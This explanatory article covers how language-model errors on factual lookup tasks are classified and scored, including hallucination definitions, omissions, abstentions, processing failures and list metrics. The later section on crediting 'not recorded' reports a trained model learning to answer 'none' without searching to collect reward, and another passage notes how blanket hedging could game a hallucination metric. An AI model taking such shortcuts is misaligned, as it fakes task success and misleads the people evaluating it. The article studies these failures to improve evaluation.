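# Hallucination, omission and processing failure: classifying and scoring language model errors on factual lookup

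## What is a factual lookup test, and what can go wrong in one?

A factual lookup test measures how well a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, reports facts from a set of records. The evaluator supplies a table, a database or a batch of files, asks a question about them, and compares the model's reply with a prepared answer. Interest in these tests is largely practical. *EHRSQL* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) describes hospital staff who can query patient records only through predefined routes unless they have special training. A model that turned ordinary questions into database queries would let staff go beyond those routes without the training, provided its answers matched the records.

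### Records, questions and reference answers

A *record* is one entry in a collection, such as one patient or one product. A *field* is a kind of information that each entry has a place for, such as a date or a price. Tables usually give each record a row and each field a column. A value is meaningful only when both its record and its field are known. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) makes this point by contrasting tables with prose, where word order carries meaning. In the register below, the column shows that the first 25 °C is a storage limit, and the row shows that it applies to Calvorin 10 mg. The register, its products and its companies are invented.

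| Entry | Medicine | Strength | Licence holder | Approval date | Store below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calvorin | 10 mg | Hale & Orme | 14 March 2016 | 25 °C |
| 2 | Calvorin | 20 mg | Hale & Orme | 2 June 2019 | 25 °C |
| 3 | Ostrevane | 50 mg | Nordvik Labs | 9 September 2014 | 8 °C |
| 4 | Pelmadine | 5 mg | Nordvik Labs | 21 January 2021 | (blank) |

A *factual lookup question* asks for something stored in the records, so anyone can check the answer against them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use a strict version in *NEEDLEINATABLE*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) covering 750 tables, in which the answer is the content of one cell and requires no counting, adding or comparing, as in "What is the result on 20 August 1960". Other tests allow more. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) distinguish simple lookup from lookup under a condition and from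 multi-item lookup, where the answer is a set of values, and found multi-item questions among the hardest for models. The hospital questions of Lee and colleagues range from a patient's birthdate, which is plain lookup, to the five diagnoses with the lowest four-year survival rate, which takes a lot of calculation.

One question about the medicines register is "What is the approval date of Calvorin 20 mg, and below what temperature should it be stored?" Answering it requires two fields of one record and no arithmetic. The *reference answer*, the answer that the evaluator treats as correct, is "2 June 2019; 25 °C".

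The method used to produce a reference answer affects what counts as correct. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), which uses the databases of a fictional company, computes its answer key by running every question against the finished tables, so rows that satisfy a question by coincidence also count. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, attach a tolerance to many numerical answers. For example, the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and any answer between 33.7586 and 33.8022 passes. An approval date needs no tolerance, but it needs a format rule, because "02/06/2019" means 2 June to a British reader and 6 February to an American one.

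### Lookup, recall and questions without an answer

*SimpleQA Verified* tests recall, although its questions resemble lookup questions. The model gets no records and has to answer from facts it picked up in training. When Haas and colleagues gave models tools such as search, scores rose to nearly perfect, so they recommend the benchmark only for testing unaided recall.

A recall score is a poor guide to how a model handles supplied material. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on both kinds of task. When answers had to stay within a supplied document, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. On unaided recall, Claude scored 30.6% and o3 scored 57.1%. The document task requires long written responses rather than single values, so these are not lookup scores, but such a large reversal makes it hard to justify using one kind of test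 as a proxy for the other. An invented register has the added benefit that no model can have learned its contents in training, so a correct answer has to come from the table or a lucky guess.

Some questions have no answer in the records. The storage limit of Pelmadine is blank, so the reference answer to a question about it is "not recorded". A question about Calvorin's side effects has no answer either, because the register has no column for side effects. Evaluators call such questions *unanswerable*, and good tests deliberately include them, since otherwise a model that always supplies some value would never be penalized for doing so. They make up a third of the test questions in *EHRSQL*, and Lee and colleagues took them from a poll of hospital staff. One asks for a patient's next hospital visit, which the database does not hold. Another asks which medication to avoid during a procedure,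 which requires outside medical knowledge.

Unanswerable questions also vary in difficulty. *SCARE* (2025), another test on health records, includes small talk about coffee, which a model should recognise easily, and questions about plausible columns that the database does not have. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) lists further types that its own test sets lack, including ambiguous questions and questions with false premises, such as which Dutch cities have more inhabitants than Amsterdam. The evaluator also has to check that these questions really are unanswerable. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, a language model drafts each question and must name the table or column that an answer would require. The system then rejects the question if the database has that information.

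### Five steps from question to score

A factual lookup test has five steps between the question and the score. The model receives the records, finds the right entry, reads the value there and writes an answer, which a grader then labels. A fault at any step can produce the same score.

In many products, a separate piece of software opens the file and passes the records to the model, a step that is easy to overlook. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole chain by giving Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to public chat products in April and May 2026. On Excel files, GPT-5.5 Thinking got 72.6% of the checked statements right, Claude Opus 4.7 got 71.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 61.0%. Office-literate people who read the files once got 45.9%, so the questions were not trivial. All three products scored between 78% and 86% on formally defined Excel tables,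 but only 48% to 58% on blocks of cells that look like a table without being registered as one. The results don't show whether the file reader or the model lost track of the rows and columns, which matters to someone choosing a model but may not matter to someone choosing a product.

To find the entry, a model must match the question to a row and a column. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary lookup questions with questions that gave only a position, such as the third row and fourth column. GPT-4o correctly answered 68.3% of the lookup questions and 26.0% of the positional ones. The researchers infer that models find cells mainly by following words that the question shares with the table, and have a weaker grasp of the grid itself. The models tested are now old, but if the inference still holds, one would expect errors on the two Calvorin rows, which differ only in strength and date.

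A model can then misread the table and still give the right answer. In the Calvorin question, a model that took the storage limit from entry 1 would report 25 °C and get full marks, because both strengths have the same limit. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched models' written reasoning for table values that the models had misquoted or skipped. On one set of table questions, 14% of the responses from the small model Qwen3-8B contained such an error. Of those faulty responses, 47% still reached the correct final answer, so a grader who looks only at final answers would miss them.

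A model can search well and still fail to write the answer. In *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), where models search the Korean web and return what they find as a table, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no scorable table on 24% of tasks. The other systems in the test rarely failed this way.

The grader may be a person, a program that compares strings, or another language model. Mistakes in grading are the evaluator's errors. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) classifies them as "format error", which covers answers that are right in meaning but fail an exact match with the reference. These errors can distort comparisons between models. Ahsan and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one from the same family under exact matching. Much of the gap disappeared when they relaxed the matching rule, because the larger model had often given the right answer in the wrong form.

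A wrong answer therefore doesn't show which step failed. One way to find out is to bypass a step. The experiments in *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) include conditions in which the model receives the correct pages directly, so a failed search cannot explain any remaining error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for diagnosing errors from the logs. If the material that reached the model lacked the needed fact, the rule attributes the error to the search. If the fact was there but the answer departs from the material, it attributes the error to the model's reading or writing. If both the material and the answer look sound, the reference answer or the grader is probably wrong, and a person should check. The rule identified the planted cause in 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers, though real errors are likely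 to be less clear-cut than planted ones.

### One question, six outcomes

Here are six possible replies to the Calvorin question, with the label that each would get.

| Model's reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "2 June 2019; below 25 °C." | Correct | Both values match entry 2 |
| "11 October 2018; below 25 °C." | Hallucination (fabrication) | The date appears nowhere in the register |
| "14 March 2016; below 25 °C." | Hallucination (misreference) | The date belongs to Calvorin 10 mg |
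| "2 June 2019." | Omission | The register has the storage limit and the reply leaves it out |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | The model declines to answer |
| "The approval date of Calvorin 20 mg is" | Processing failure | The output breaks off before any value |

A *hallucination* is a claim presented as fact that the records do not support. A user who sees only the reply cannot tell fabrication from misreference without checking whether the wrong value appears elsewhere in the register. Shaik and colleagues report a case of fabrication in which a model gave a company's 2025 revenue as $2,949 million. The annual filing has $2,977 million, and the wrong figure appears nowhere in the relevant part of the document.

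They also describe a model that entered "N/A" for figures that the source document states clearly. This error, a false "not recorded", differs from abstaining with "I don't know" because it makes an untrue claim about the source rather than a statement about the model. For example, if a model answers "The register gives no approval date for Calvorin 20 mg" when the register does give one, a user who believes the answer will stop looking. The same answer about Pelmadine's storage limit would be correct, because the register doesn't give one.

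Hallucination, omission and processing failure are a working scheme, and studies classify errors differently. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) found "no one accepted taxonomy of errors" in its own field, and record lookup has none either. Yang and colleagues group fabrications and misreferences as "incorrect citation". Ahsan and colleagues separate a "wrong table cell" from an "off-table answer", but their off-table group includes both invented values and replies that the answer cannot be determined. The table above would count those replies as abstentions or false "not recorded" answers. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) sorts errors into hallucination, omission and incompleteness, and has no category for outputs that nobody can score. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) treats an empty answer as one kind of answer failure, alongside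 incorrect and unsupported answers.

These choices change the numbers. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, a study of models that extract data from research articles, uses labels including "missing", "incorrect" and "fabricated". Fabrications were only 2.7% of ChatGPT-4o's errors on background data. That figure is a share of errors rather than of all answers, so it isn't a hallucination rate. It may also leave out some hallucinations, because a value copied from the wrong place could be labelled "incorrect" but counts as a hallucination in the scheme above. How broadly to define hallucination is disputed.

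### Two models at 80%

Suppose the register grows to several hundred entries and two models each answer the same 200 answerable questions. Each reply gets one label, and neither model abstains. The counts are invented.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 160 |
| Hallucination | 28 | 8 |
| Omission | 8 | 20 |
| Processing failure | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is 80% (160 out of 200) for both models. But their *error profiles*, the way their failures divide among the categories, are very different. Model A hallucinates on 28 of the 200 questions, or 14%, and Model B on 8, or 4%. The difference looks larger if the *denominator*, the set of cases over which one calculates the rate, is each model's 40 failures instead of all 200 questions. Hallucinations are 70% of Model A's failures and 20% of Model B's.

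Which model is better depends on the use. Someone who acts on approval dates without checking them would probably prefer B, which makes far fewer unsupported claims. But B also doesn't fully answer 32 of the questions, against 12 for A. Some of these gaps are easy to see, such as a reply that gives a date but no storage limit, but a list of nine medicines can look complete when it should have had ten. Plain accuracy counts all these failures the same, while a score that takes off extra points for wrong answers could put B well ahead.

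## When is a wrong answer a hallucination?

Model A's count of 28 hallucinations in the example above depends on the definition of hallucination, and researchers use at least three. The broadest covers any wrong answer. Another covers any claim that the source does not support, even if the claim is true. The narrowest covers only invented content that the model states with confidence.

These definitions classify some answers about the medicines register differently. A misreference, such as "14 March 2016" for Calvorin 20 mg, is wrong and unsupported but not invented, so the narrowest definition excludes it. That definition also excludes "possibly 11 October 2018", which is invented but not confident. If a model gives the right date and adds that the tablets should be taken with food, the added claim may well be true, in which case it is not a hallucination under the broadest definition. It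 is still one under the second definition, because the register has no information about food.

A published hallucination rate could be based on any of these. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. The researchers also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, and 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had made that distinction.

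*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif et al., 2026) uses a very broad rule. Its annotators checked 4,000 answers that an Arabic model gave from memory, and labelled an answer hallucinated if it contained even one incorrect, unsupported or misleading claim, including when the main answer was right. Nonsensical and unusable replies got the same label, though some would be processing failures in the scheme used here. Under this rule, 44.7% of the answers were hallucinations. The annotators also marked the exact words that were wrong, so someone who prefers a narrower definition could recalculate the rate.

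### What the answer is compared with

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination by what the model had access to. An *intrinsic* hallucination conflicts with the input, such as a supplied document, and an *extrinsic* one conflicts with the training data. The paper treats *factuality*, correctness about the outside world, separately. A model that repeats a mistake from its training data is therefore factually wrong but not hallucinating, and a true statement can be a hallucination if it departs from the input.

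Suppose the register lists the approval date of Calvorin 20 mg as 2 June 2019, and the regulator later corrects the date to 3 June but nobody updates the register. A lookup test should still mark "2 June 2019" correct, because that is the date in the register. If a model answers "3 June 2019" from memory, its answer is true but is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the register. An evaluator who gives that answer credit is no longer measuring lookup, although a pharmacist might prefer it.

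Extrinsic hallucination is harder to test because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data because they assume most advanced models have trained on it. They generate 5,000 short questions from its pages, count refusals separately, and calculate the hallucination rate over the questions the model attempted. Llama 3.1 405B refused 56.8% of the questions and got 26.8% of the rest wrong, while GPT-4o refused 4.1% and got 45.2% of the rest wrong.

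Record lookup needs no stand-in because the evaluator has the records. The intrinsic/extrinsic split is also less useful there. Fabrication and misreference are both intrinsic when they conflict with a recorded value. An invented side effect of Calvorin could be either intrinsic or extrinsic, because Bang and colleagues' intrinsic type includes claims that the input does not support, and their extrinsic type covers claims that can "neither be supported nor refuted by" the input.

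*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats these disagreements as different answers to the same three questions: what counts as true, which part of it the model is given, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In its example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for Holmes's address replies that he is fictional and has no real one. Someone who works on summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who takes the real world as the reference would not. A lookup test would naturally treat the register as true and as overriding anything the model remembers. The remaining question, what the model is given, matters when software passes on only some of the rows, because a reply of "not recorded" may then be false about the register but accurate about the rows the model received.

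### Wrong answers with a warning attached

Evaluators who agree on the source can still disagree about hedged answers. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had 17 models answer 827 Arabic questions from memory. They count every hallucination as an error, but a wrong answer given with hesitation or doubt is an error and not a hallucination. For example, one question asks when the schistosomiasis worm was discovered, which was in 1851. "It was discovered in 1860" would be a hallucination, but "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1860" would not. Phrases such as "many people believe" don't exempt a wrong answer. This seems right, since they attribute a claim to other people without warning the reader that it may be false.

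*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the main argument for not counting hedged errors as hallucinations. Models can't reliably identify their own wrong answers, so abstaining to avoid errors also withholds many correct answers. In the paper's simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% this way meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. A hedged answer still gives the reader the information, with a warning to check it.

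A hedged error should be exempt from counting as a hallucination only if the model's hedging varies with its actual uncertainty. If a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone identify the wrong answers. If a scoring rule exempted every hedged error, this model could reach a hallucination rate of zero by adding "I think" to every reply, without correcting any errors.

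Kim and colleagues' results show how much exempting expressions of doubt can change a hallucination rate. They repeated questions that two small models had answered wrongly from memory, varying the wording, instructions and settings. If any version produced the correct answer, they called the error a *semantic illusion*, meaning that the model could recall the fact but had misapplied it. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called the error a *confabulation*. If no version produced the correct answer but at least one produced an expression of doubt, they classified the question as expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination.

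When the instructions asked only for an answer, 2% of the errors fell into the uncertainty category. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", that share rose to 32% and the hallucination share fell from 98% to 68%. But the label applies to the question rather than to a particular reply, so an error could leave the hallucination count even if the model gave the same confident wrong answer to the original question in both cases.

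All of this evidence comes from recall. Yona and colleagues exclude answers that contradict a supplied source, and their argument is weaker for those answers. A model working from memory may have no way to find a fact it never learned, but a model given the register can read the correct row, and "I think it was 14 March 2016" is a poor substitute for doing so. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) comes closer to record lookup because it tests whether a model makes up a value missing from a supplied document. Expressing doubt is more useful when the value is missing, although "not recorded" would be a better answer than a hedged guess.

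Hedging makes a wrong value in a record less harmful if a person reads the warning and checks the register, but then the lookup has saved that person little work. If a program extracts the value and stores it in a database, the wrong value is stored without the warning. A hedge helps more when it points to a specific problem, such as "there are two Calvorin entries, and this date is for the 10 mg strength".

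Hallucination here means a claim presented as fact, so a clearly hedged wrong date is a wrong answer but not a hallucination. It is safest to count hedged wrong values separately, so that readers can add them back, and not to mix them with abstentions, which give no wrong value for anyone to copy.

### One set of references, three rates

A study of medical citations shows how much a result can depend on the definition of hallucination alone. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. On 10 March 2026 they asked each model for ten recent references on each of ten topics, 300 in total. They used the paid web versions with search turned off, and told the models to answer from training data and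 not to fabricate. The study therefore tests recall, but the answers, like records, have fields for author, title, journal, year, volume and page.

Two specialists looked up each reference in PubMed and other databases and scored it from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had produced it. A fully accurate reference got 0. One with a minor error, such as a typo in an author's name or a volume number, got 1. One with a major error, such as the wrong author, journal or year, got 2. A reference that did not exist got 3. The researchers counted any reference that scored 1 or more as a hallucination, but called it a "fabrication" only if it scored 3.

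| What counts | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.3 | Grok-4 | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any inaccuracy (scores 1 to 3) | 23% | 69% | 73% | 55.0% |
| Major error or nonexistent (2 or 3) | 10% | 44% | 66% | 40.0% |
| Nonexistent (3) | 8% | 27% | 50% | 28.3% |

The same 300 references therefore give a hallucination rate of 55.0% if any inaccuracy counts, or 28.3% if only nonexistent references count. The definition also affects the comparison between models. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 had similar numbers of faulty references, 69 and 73, but 42 of GPT-5.3's were real publications with wrong details, compared with 23 of Grok-4's. The gap in nonexistent references, 27% against 50%, is uncertain. Seifi and Seyfi ran each topic only once per model, and the difference was not statistically significant after they allowed for the similarity of references from the same session.

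The distinction between a typo and a nonexistent paper makes sense for someone trying to find a paper. It is less useful for a register, where the field is often the whole answer. A reader can usually still find an article if one digit of its volume number is wrong, but an approval date with a wrong digit is a wrong answer.

The scale also can't separate fabrication from misreference within a real citation. A wrong author scores 2 whether the model made up the name or took it from another paper.

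### Inferences that the source supports

Some claims appear nowhere in the source but can be inferred from it with varying certainty. Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues (2026) put these in a separate category in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*. They compared discharge reports that GPT-5.2 wrote from rehabilitation patients' notes with reports by hospital staff. For an exploratory check, they split ten reports into phrases, removed headings, and classified the remaining 1,190 phrases. They called a phrase a *deduction* if the notes didn't state it but a clinician could reasonably infer it, and a *hallucination* if it was clearly wrong or if the notes neither stated it nor allowed the inference.

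Overall, 19.7% of the phrases were deductions and 9.0% were hallucinations. These totals include two human-written reports, which had the highest hallucination rate. The last column below adds the two categories, as an evaluator would if every claim had to appear in the notes.

| Report | Phrases | Deductions | Hallucinations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 297 | 11.1% | 22.6% | 33.7% |
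| AI, one prompt for the whole report | 252 | 21.8% | 6.3% | 28.2% |
| AI, one prompt per section | 488 | 25.2% | 1.4% | 26.6% |
| AI, separate extraction and writing prompts | 153 | 15.0% | 11.1% | 26.1% |
| All ten reports | 1,190 | 19.7% | 9.0% | 28.7% |

Under the stricter rule, the three AI methods have similar rates, from 26% to 28%. If deductions are allowed, their rates range from 1.4% to 11.1%. With only two or three reports of each kind, the ranking of the methods is weak evidence, but how inferences are treated can determine whether the methods appear to differ. The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because staff may have written down things they saw on the ward that were never recorded in the notes. Such statements would be unsupported but not false.

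In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o summarized 31 phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks, and resident physicians rated each summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including freedom from hallucination. The study defined a hallucination as information that a listener could not verify in the recording, and it had no separate category for inferences. Raters therefore marked summaries down for describing a patient's circulation as stable or unstable when the callers had only given vital signs or said that the patient looked pale, though they didn't report these inferences as inaccurate. Freedom from hallucination averaged 4.4, tied for the lowest score, and the researchers suggest rating fabrication and valid inference separately in future.

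The instructions caused part of the problem because they required the number of minutes since the chest pain began, which a caller may never have stated. Seven of the 31 summaries contained inferences about timing. It is unreasonable to penalize the model for calculating a value that the instructions required.

Some inferences were also riskier than others. In one call the patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the model supplied a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. That diagnosis is plausible, but other conditions can also cause confusion in a patient with cirrhosis. Several times the model reported that a drug had been given when the caller had only considered it or had it ready, a mistake that a receiving doctor could act on.

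A register allows a stricter line between inference and hallucination than a clinical note does. No cell states that "Calvorin 20 mg was approved after Calvorin 10 mg", but the register supports the claim because it follows from the two approval dates. "Pelmadine should be stored below 8 °C, like Nordvik's other product" is a guess from one similar row, and it is a hallucination if the model presents it as fact. This issue rarely arises with questions about the content of one cell, which is a good reason to keep them separate from questions that need reasoning.

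### Telling fabrication from misreference

In ordinary prose, it can take an expert to tell whether a model invented a claim or took it from somewhere else. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a model's answers about the scientists' own papers. Their scheme classifies mixed-up sources as "reference confusion", separately from hallucinations such as invented numbers and citations. Of the ten scientists who tested the scheme, only one noticed false citation details without prompting, because the scientist's own name was wrong. Several more found such errors once they had a checklist.

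Structured records make the distinction mechanical, because every value has a known row and field. For a wrong value, a program can do the following:

1. Put the answer and the records into one format, so that "2 June 2019" and "2019-06-02" match.
2. Confirm that the value differs from the one in the requested row and field.
3. Search all the records for the value. If it appears nowhere, label it a fabrication.
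4. If it does appear, label it a misreference and note the row and field where it was found.

The model's wrong answer, "14 March 2016", is the approval date in entry 1, so it matches the right field in the wrong row. If the model had answered "Hale & Orme" instead, it would have given the wrong field from the right row.

The classification depends on how much of the source document the program searches. The wrong revenue figure that Shaik and colleagues reported is absent from the relevant part of the company's filing, but if it appeared elsewhere in the filing, a full search would classify it as a misreference. Questions that involve arithmetic need separate treatment because an incorrect sum will usually match no cell and would look like a fabrication.

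Chance matches are a bigger problem. Suppose the register has 400 entries, each with a different approval date, spread over 20 years, or about 7,300 days. A date that a model picked at random from that period would match some entry about 5% of the time, so the program would mislabel few invented dates. But if the whole register uses only four storage limits, almost any plausible invented limit will match one of them, and the program will label nearly every wrong limit a misreference. The split is therefore worth reporting only for fields with many distinct values, such as dates, identifiers and exact prices.

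In those fields, the location of the match is good evidence of the cause. A random date would match the one for Calvorin 10 mg about once in 7,300 tries, so a model that gives that date for the 20 mg strength almost certainly took it from the neighbouring row.

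## When is an incomplete answer an omission, and how is completeness measured?

An evaluator can catch a wrong date by comparing the reply with the register. To catch missing information, the evaluator must first use the question and the register to determine what the reply should contain. For example, for the request "List Nordvik Labs' medicines with their approval dates," the reference answer is "Ostrevane 50 mg, 9 September 2014; Pelmadine 5 mg, 21 January 2021". A reply can fall short of this answer in four ways.

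| Model's reply | Kind of gap | What is absent |
|---|---|---|
| "Ostrevane 50 mg, 9 September 2014." | Partial list | One of the two medicines |
| "Ostrevane 50 mg, 9 September 2014; Pelmadine 5 mg." | Missing field | One medicine's date |
| "The register has no medicines from Nordvik Labs." | False "not recorded" | Everything, and the reply denies that it exists |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | Everything, and the reply admits it |

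Partial lists and missing fields are omissions because the reply leaves out requested information without comment. A reply of "not recorded" is both an omission and a hallucination if the information is in fact recorded, and an evaluator who counts such replies separately can see how often they occur. An abstention supplies no facts, but the reader knows that the question has not been answered.

Whether a gap is an omission depends on the request. None of these replies gives a storage limit, but that isn't an omission because nobody asked for one. If the request had been "Name one Nordvik Labs medicine", the partial list would be a complete answer.

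Evaluators handle these cases differently even in very similar tests. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had models fill in forms from PDF documents. They distinguish a field that contains a value, a field the model explicitly marks as empty, and a field absent from the output. They count an omission if the reference has a value and the field is absent, and a hallucination if the reference is empty and the model supplies a value. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in an unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, score an absent field as if the model had marked it empty. This makes sense if the user's software would store an empty cell either way, but it gives the same score to leaving out a field and wrongly marking it empty.

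### Credit for a correct "not recorded"

If "not recorded" earns no credit when a field such as Pelmadine's storage limit is blank, a model that reads the register correctly scores no better than one that makes up a temperature. Zhang and colleagues give credit for marking a blank field as empty, and they describe invented values in blank fields as the typical failure on dense forms.

Giving credit creates a different problem, because a model can earn it without searching. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to search hospital records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. No record matched 110 of their 424 validation questions, and on those questions the model earned credit only for a negative or zero answer. A model that replied "none"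 to every question without opening a record would therefore score about 26%, more than the 19.7% that Qwen3-8B scored before training.

Early in training, the model did learn this shortcut of reporting that nothing matched, which Knorr and colleagues describe as the easiest reward to get. It then learned to answer questions that required the data, but lost some accuracy on questions with no match. Overall accuracy reached 76.7%.

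The solution is to keep the credit for correct "none" answers but report questions with and without a match separately, as Knorr and colleagues do in their breakdown by record type. A model that always replied "none" would then score 100% on the 110 questions with no match and close to 0% on the other 314, so readers would not mistake it for a competent model.

### Precision, recall and F1

When an answer is a list, evaluators usually calculate precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the returned items that are correct, so false items lower it. *Recall* is the share of the correct items that the model returned, so omissions lower it. This sense of "recall" is different from answering from memory.

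Suppose a larger register lists five medicines for Nordvik Labs. A model names three of them and adds Calvorin 10 mg, which belongs to Hale & Orme.

- Precision = 3 correct items / 4 returned items = 0.75
- Recall = 3 correct items / 5 true items = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

*F1* combines the two shares into one number that is closer to the lower one. *Exact match* requires the whole list to be right, so this answer scores 0, the same as a list with no correct items.

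F1 is more informative than exact match, but it doesn't show which kind of error occurred. A model that returned all five Nordvik medicines and five from other companies would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and the same F1 of 0.67 as the four-item list. Someone recalling faulty medicines from pharmacies would much prefer the longer list, because they can cross off five wrong entries but can't add the two missing from the shorter one. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, reports categories as well as F1, and would label the four-item list "partially correct" and the ten-item list "correct with extraneous answers". But "partially correct" covers incomplete lists both with and without false items, so precision and recall are still worth reporting.

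A list question with no matching records needs its own scoring rule, because recall would be zero divided by zero. A sensible rule gives full credit for an empty list and no credit for a list containing any items.

Questions about several fields of one record raise another choice. *XQDT* (2026), a metric for checking text against the data it describes, uses these formulas:

- Precision = correct / (correct + extra + incorrect)
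- Recall = correct / (correct + omitted + incorrect)

An incorrect value lowers both precision and recall, because the reply contains something false and still lacks the right value. If a model gives three of four requested fields correctly and leaves out the fourth, its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.75. If it gets the fourth field wrong instead, both are 0.75. Zhang and colleagues treat an absent field as a wrong answer of "empty", so under their rule both replies score 0.75 on both measures. In their results, a gap between precision and recall can therefore come only from missing or extra records, not from missing fields.

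When each item in a list has several fields, the evaluator must first decide which returned record corresponds to which true one. "Ostrevane 50 mg, 21 January 2021" could be Ostrevane with a wrong date or Pelmadine with a wrong name. Zhang and colleagues pair records with an algorithm that minimizes mismatched cells, and Ferguson and colleagues use a language model. The pairing can change the number of omissions, because a returned record and a true record count as one extra and one missing record if left unpaired, but only as a wrong field if paired.

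Some evaluators skip the pairing and count values wherever they appear. *RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of this kind, calculated over cells, alongside *tuple similarity*, the share of expected rows that the model reproduced whole. Suppose a model lists both Calvorin strengths but swaps their approval dates. Every value it returned belongs in the answer, so its cell F1 is 1.00, but neither row is right, so its tuple similarity is 0. In the paper's tests, GPT-4.1 had a cell F1 of 0.65 and a tuple similarity of 0.25, which was the best of the nine models tested.

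### Longer answers lose more rows

*RelationalFactQA* tests memory by asking models to produce tables of general knowledge without giving them any records. The tables average 27 rows and five columns. Satriani and colleagues used the benchmark to show that models leave out facts they are able to state.

In one experiment, researchers asked for the surnames of the 23 Italian footballers at the 2016 European Championship. GPT-4.1 got a perfect score when surname was the only column requested, but its score for surnames fell to 0.52 when the request had 53 columns. In another experiment, a request for US counties and their states gave nearly perfect results, but when the researchers also asked for each county's area, the model returned only 51 of the 3,246 expected rows. Lack of knowledge can't explain the missing counties, since the model had listed nearly all of them in response to the shorter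 request.

The researchers then examined 100 questions that GPT-4.1 had answered imperfectly under all three ways of asking. A case could have more than one label.

| Problem | Share of the 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Right value in a different form, such as "USA" for "United States of America" | 43% |
| Misunderstood field | 41% |
| Missing rows | 30% |
| Extra rows | 13% |
| Empty result | 4% |
| Calculation error from wrong base data | 1% |

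Missing rows were more than twice as common as extra rows. GPT-4.1 left out rows in 30% of the imperfect cases, not 30% of all its answers. The most common problem was a fault in the matching rule, so some of the apparent gaps in the model's tables were not real.

Numerical conditions caused most of the missing rows. About 80% of those cases involved a condition such as "greater than" or "less than". The model also returned extra rows. When asked for Americans born in 1937, it listed Americans born in other years and gave 1937 as their birth year, so each extra row also contained a false date.

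GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may well do better. But models still had trouble with long lists in Zhang and colleagues' July 2026 tests, even with the document supplied. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on documents of more than 50 pages. Commercial models often read individual values correctly but stopped before the end of a long list. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, and its product ranked first, with 96.6% and 94.4% on the same two groups of documents. The company therefore has an interest in the comparison, but the drop on long documents is too large to dismiss for that reason.

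The length of the answer may matter more than the length of the source. Models did best on the longest documents that Ferguson and colleagues used, credit agreements averaging 137 pages, because each one required only a few values. Models did far worse on research papers, which were much shorter but could contain more than 100 citations to copy out. Some of that difference comes from outputs that were unusable as a whole, so it does not measure omission alone.

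### When some facts matter more than others

F1 is poorly suited to a broad question such as "What dish is this, and how is it prepared?" because it gives every item equal weight and requires the evaluator to list all the right answers. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a test of completeness for such questions. Its 1,813 questions are about photographs, mostly from smart glasses, and models answer them at length without being given any records.

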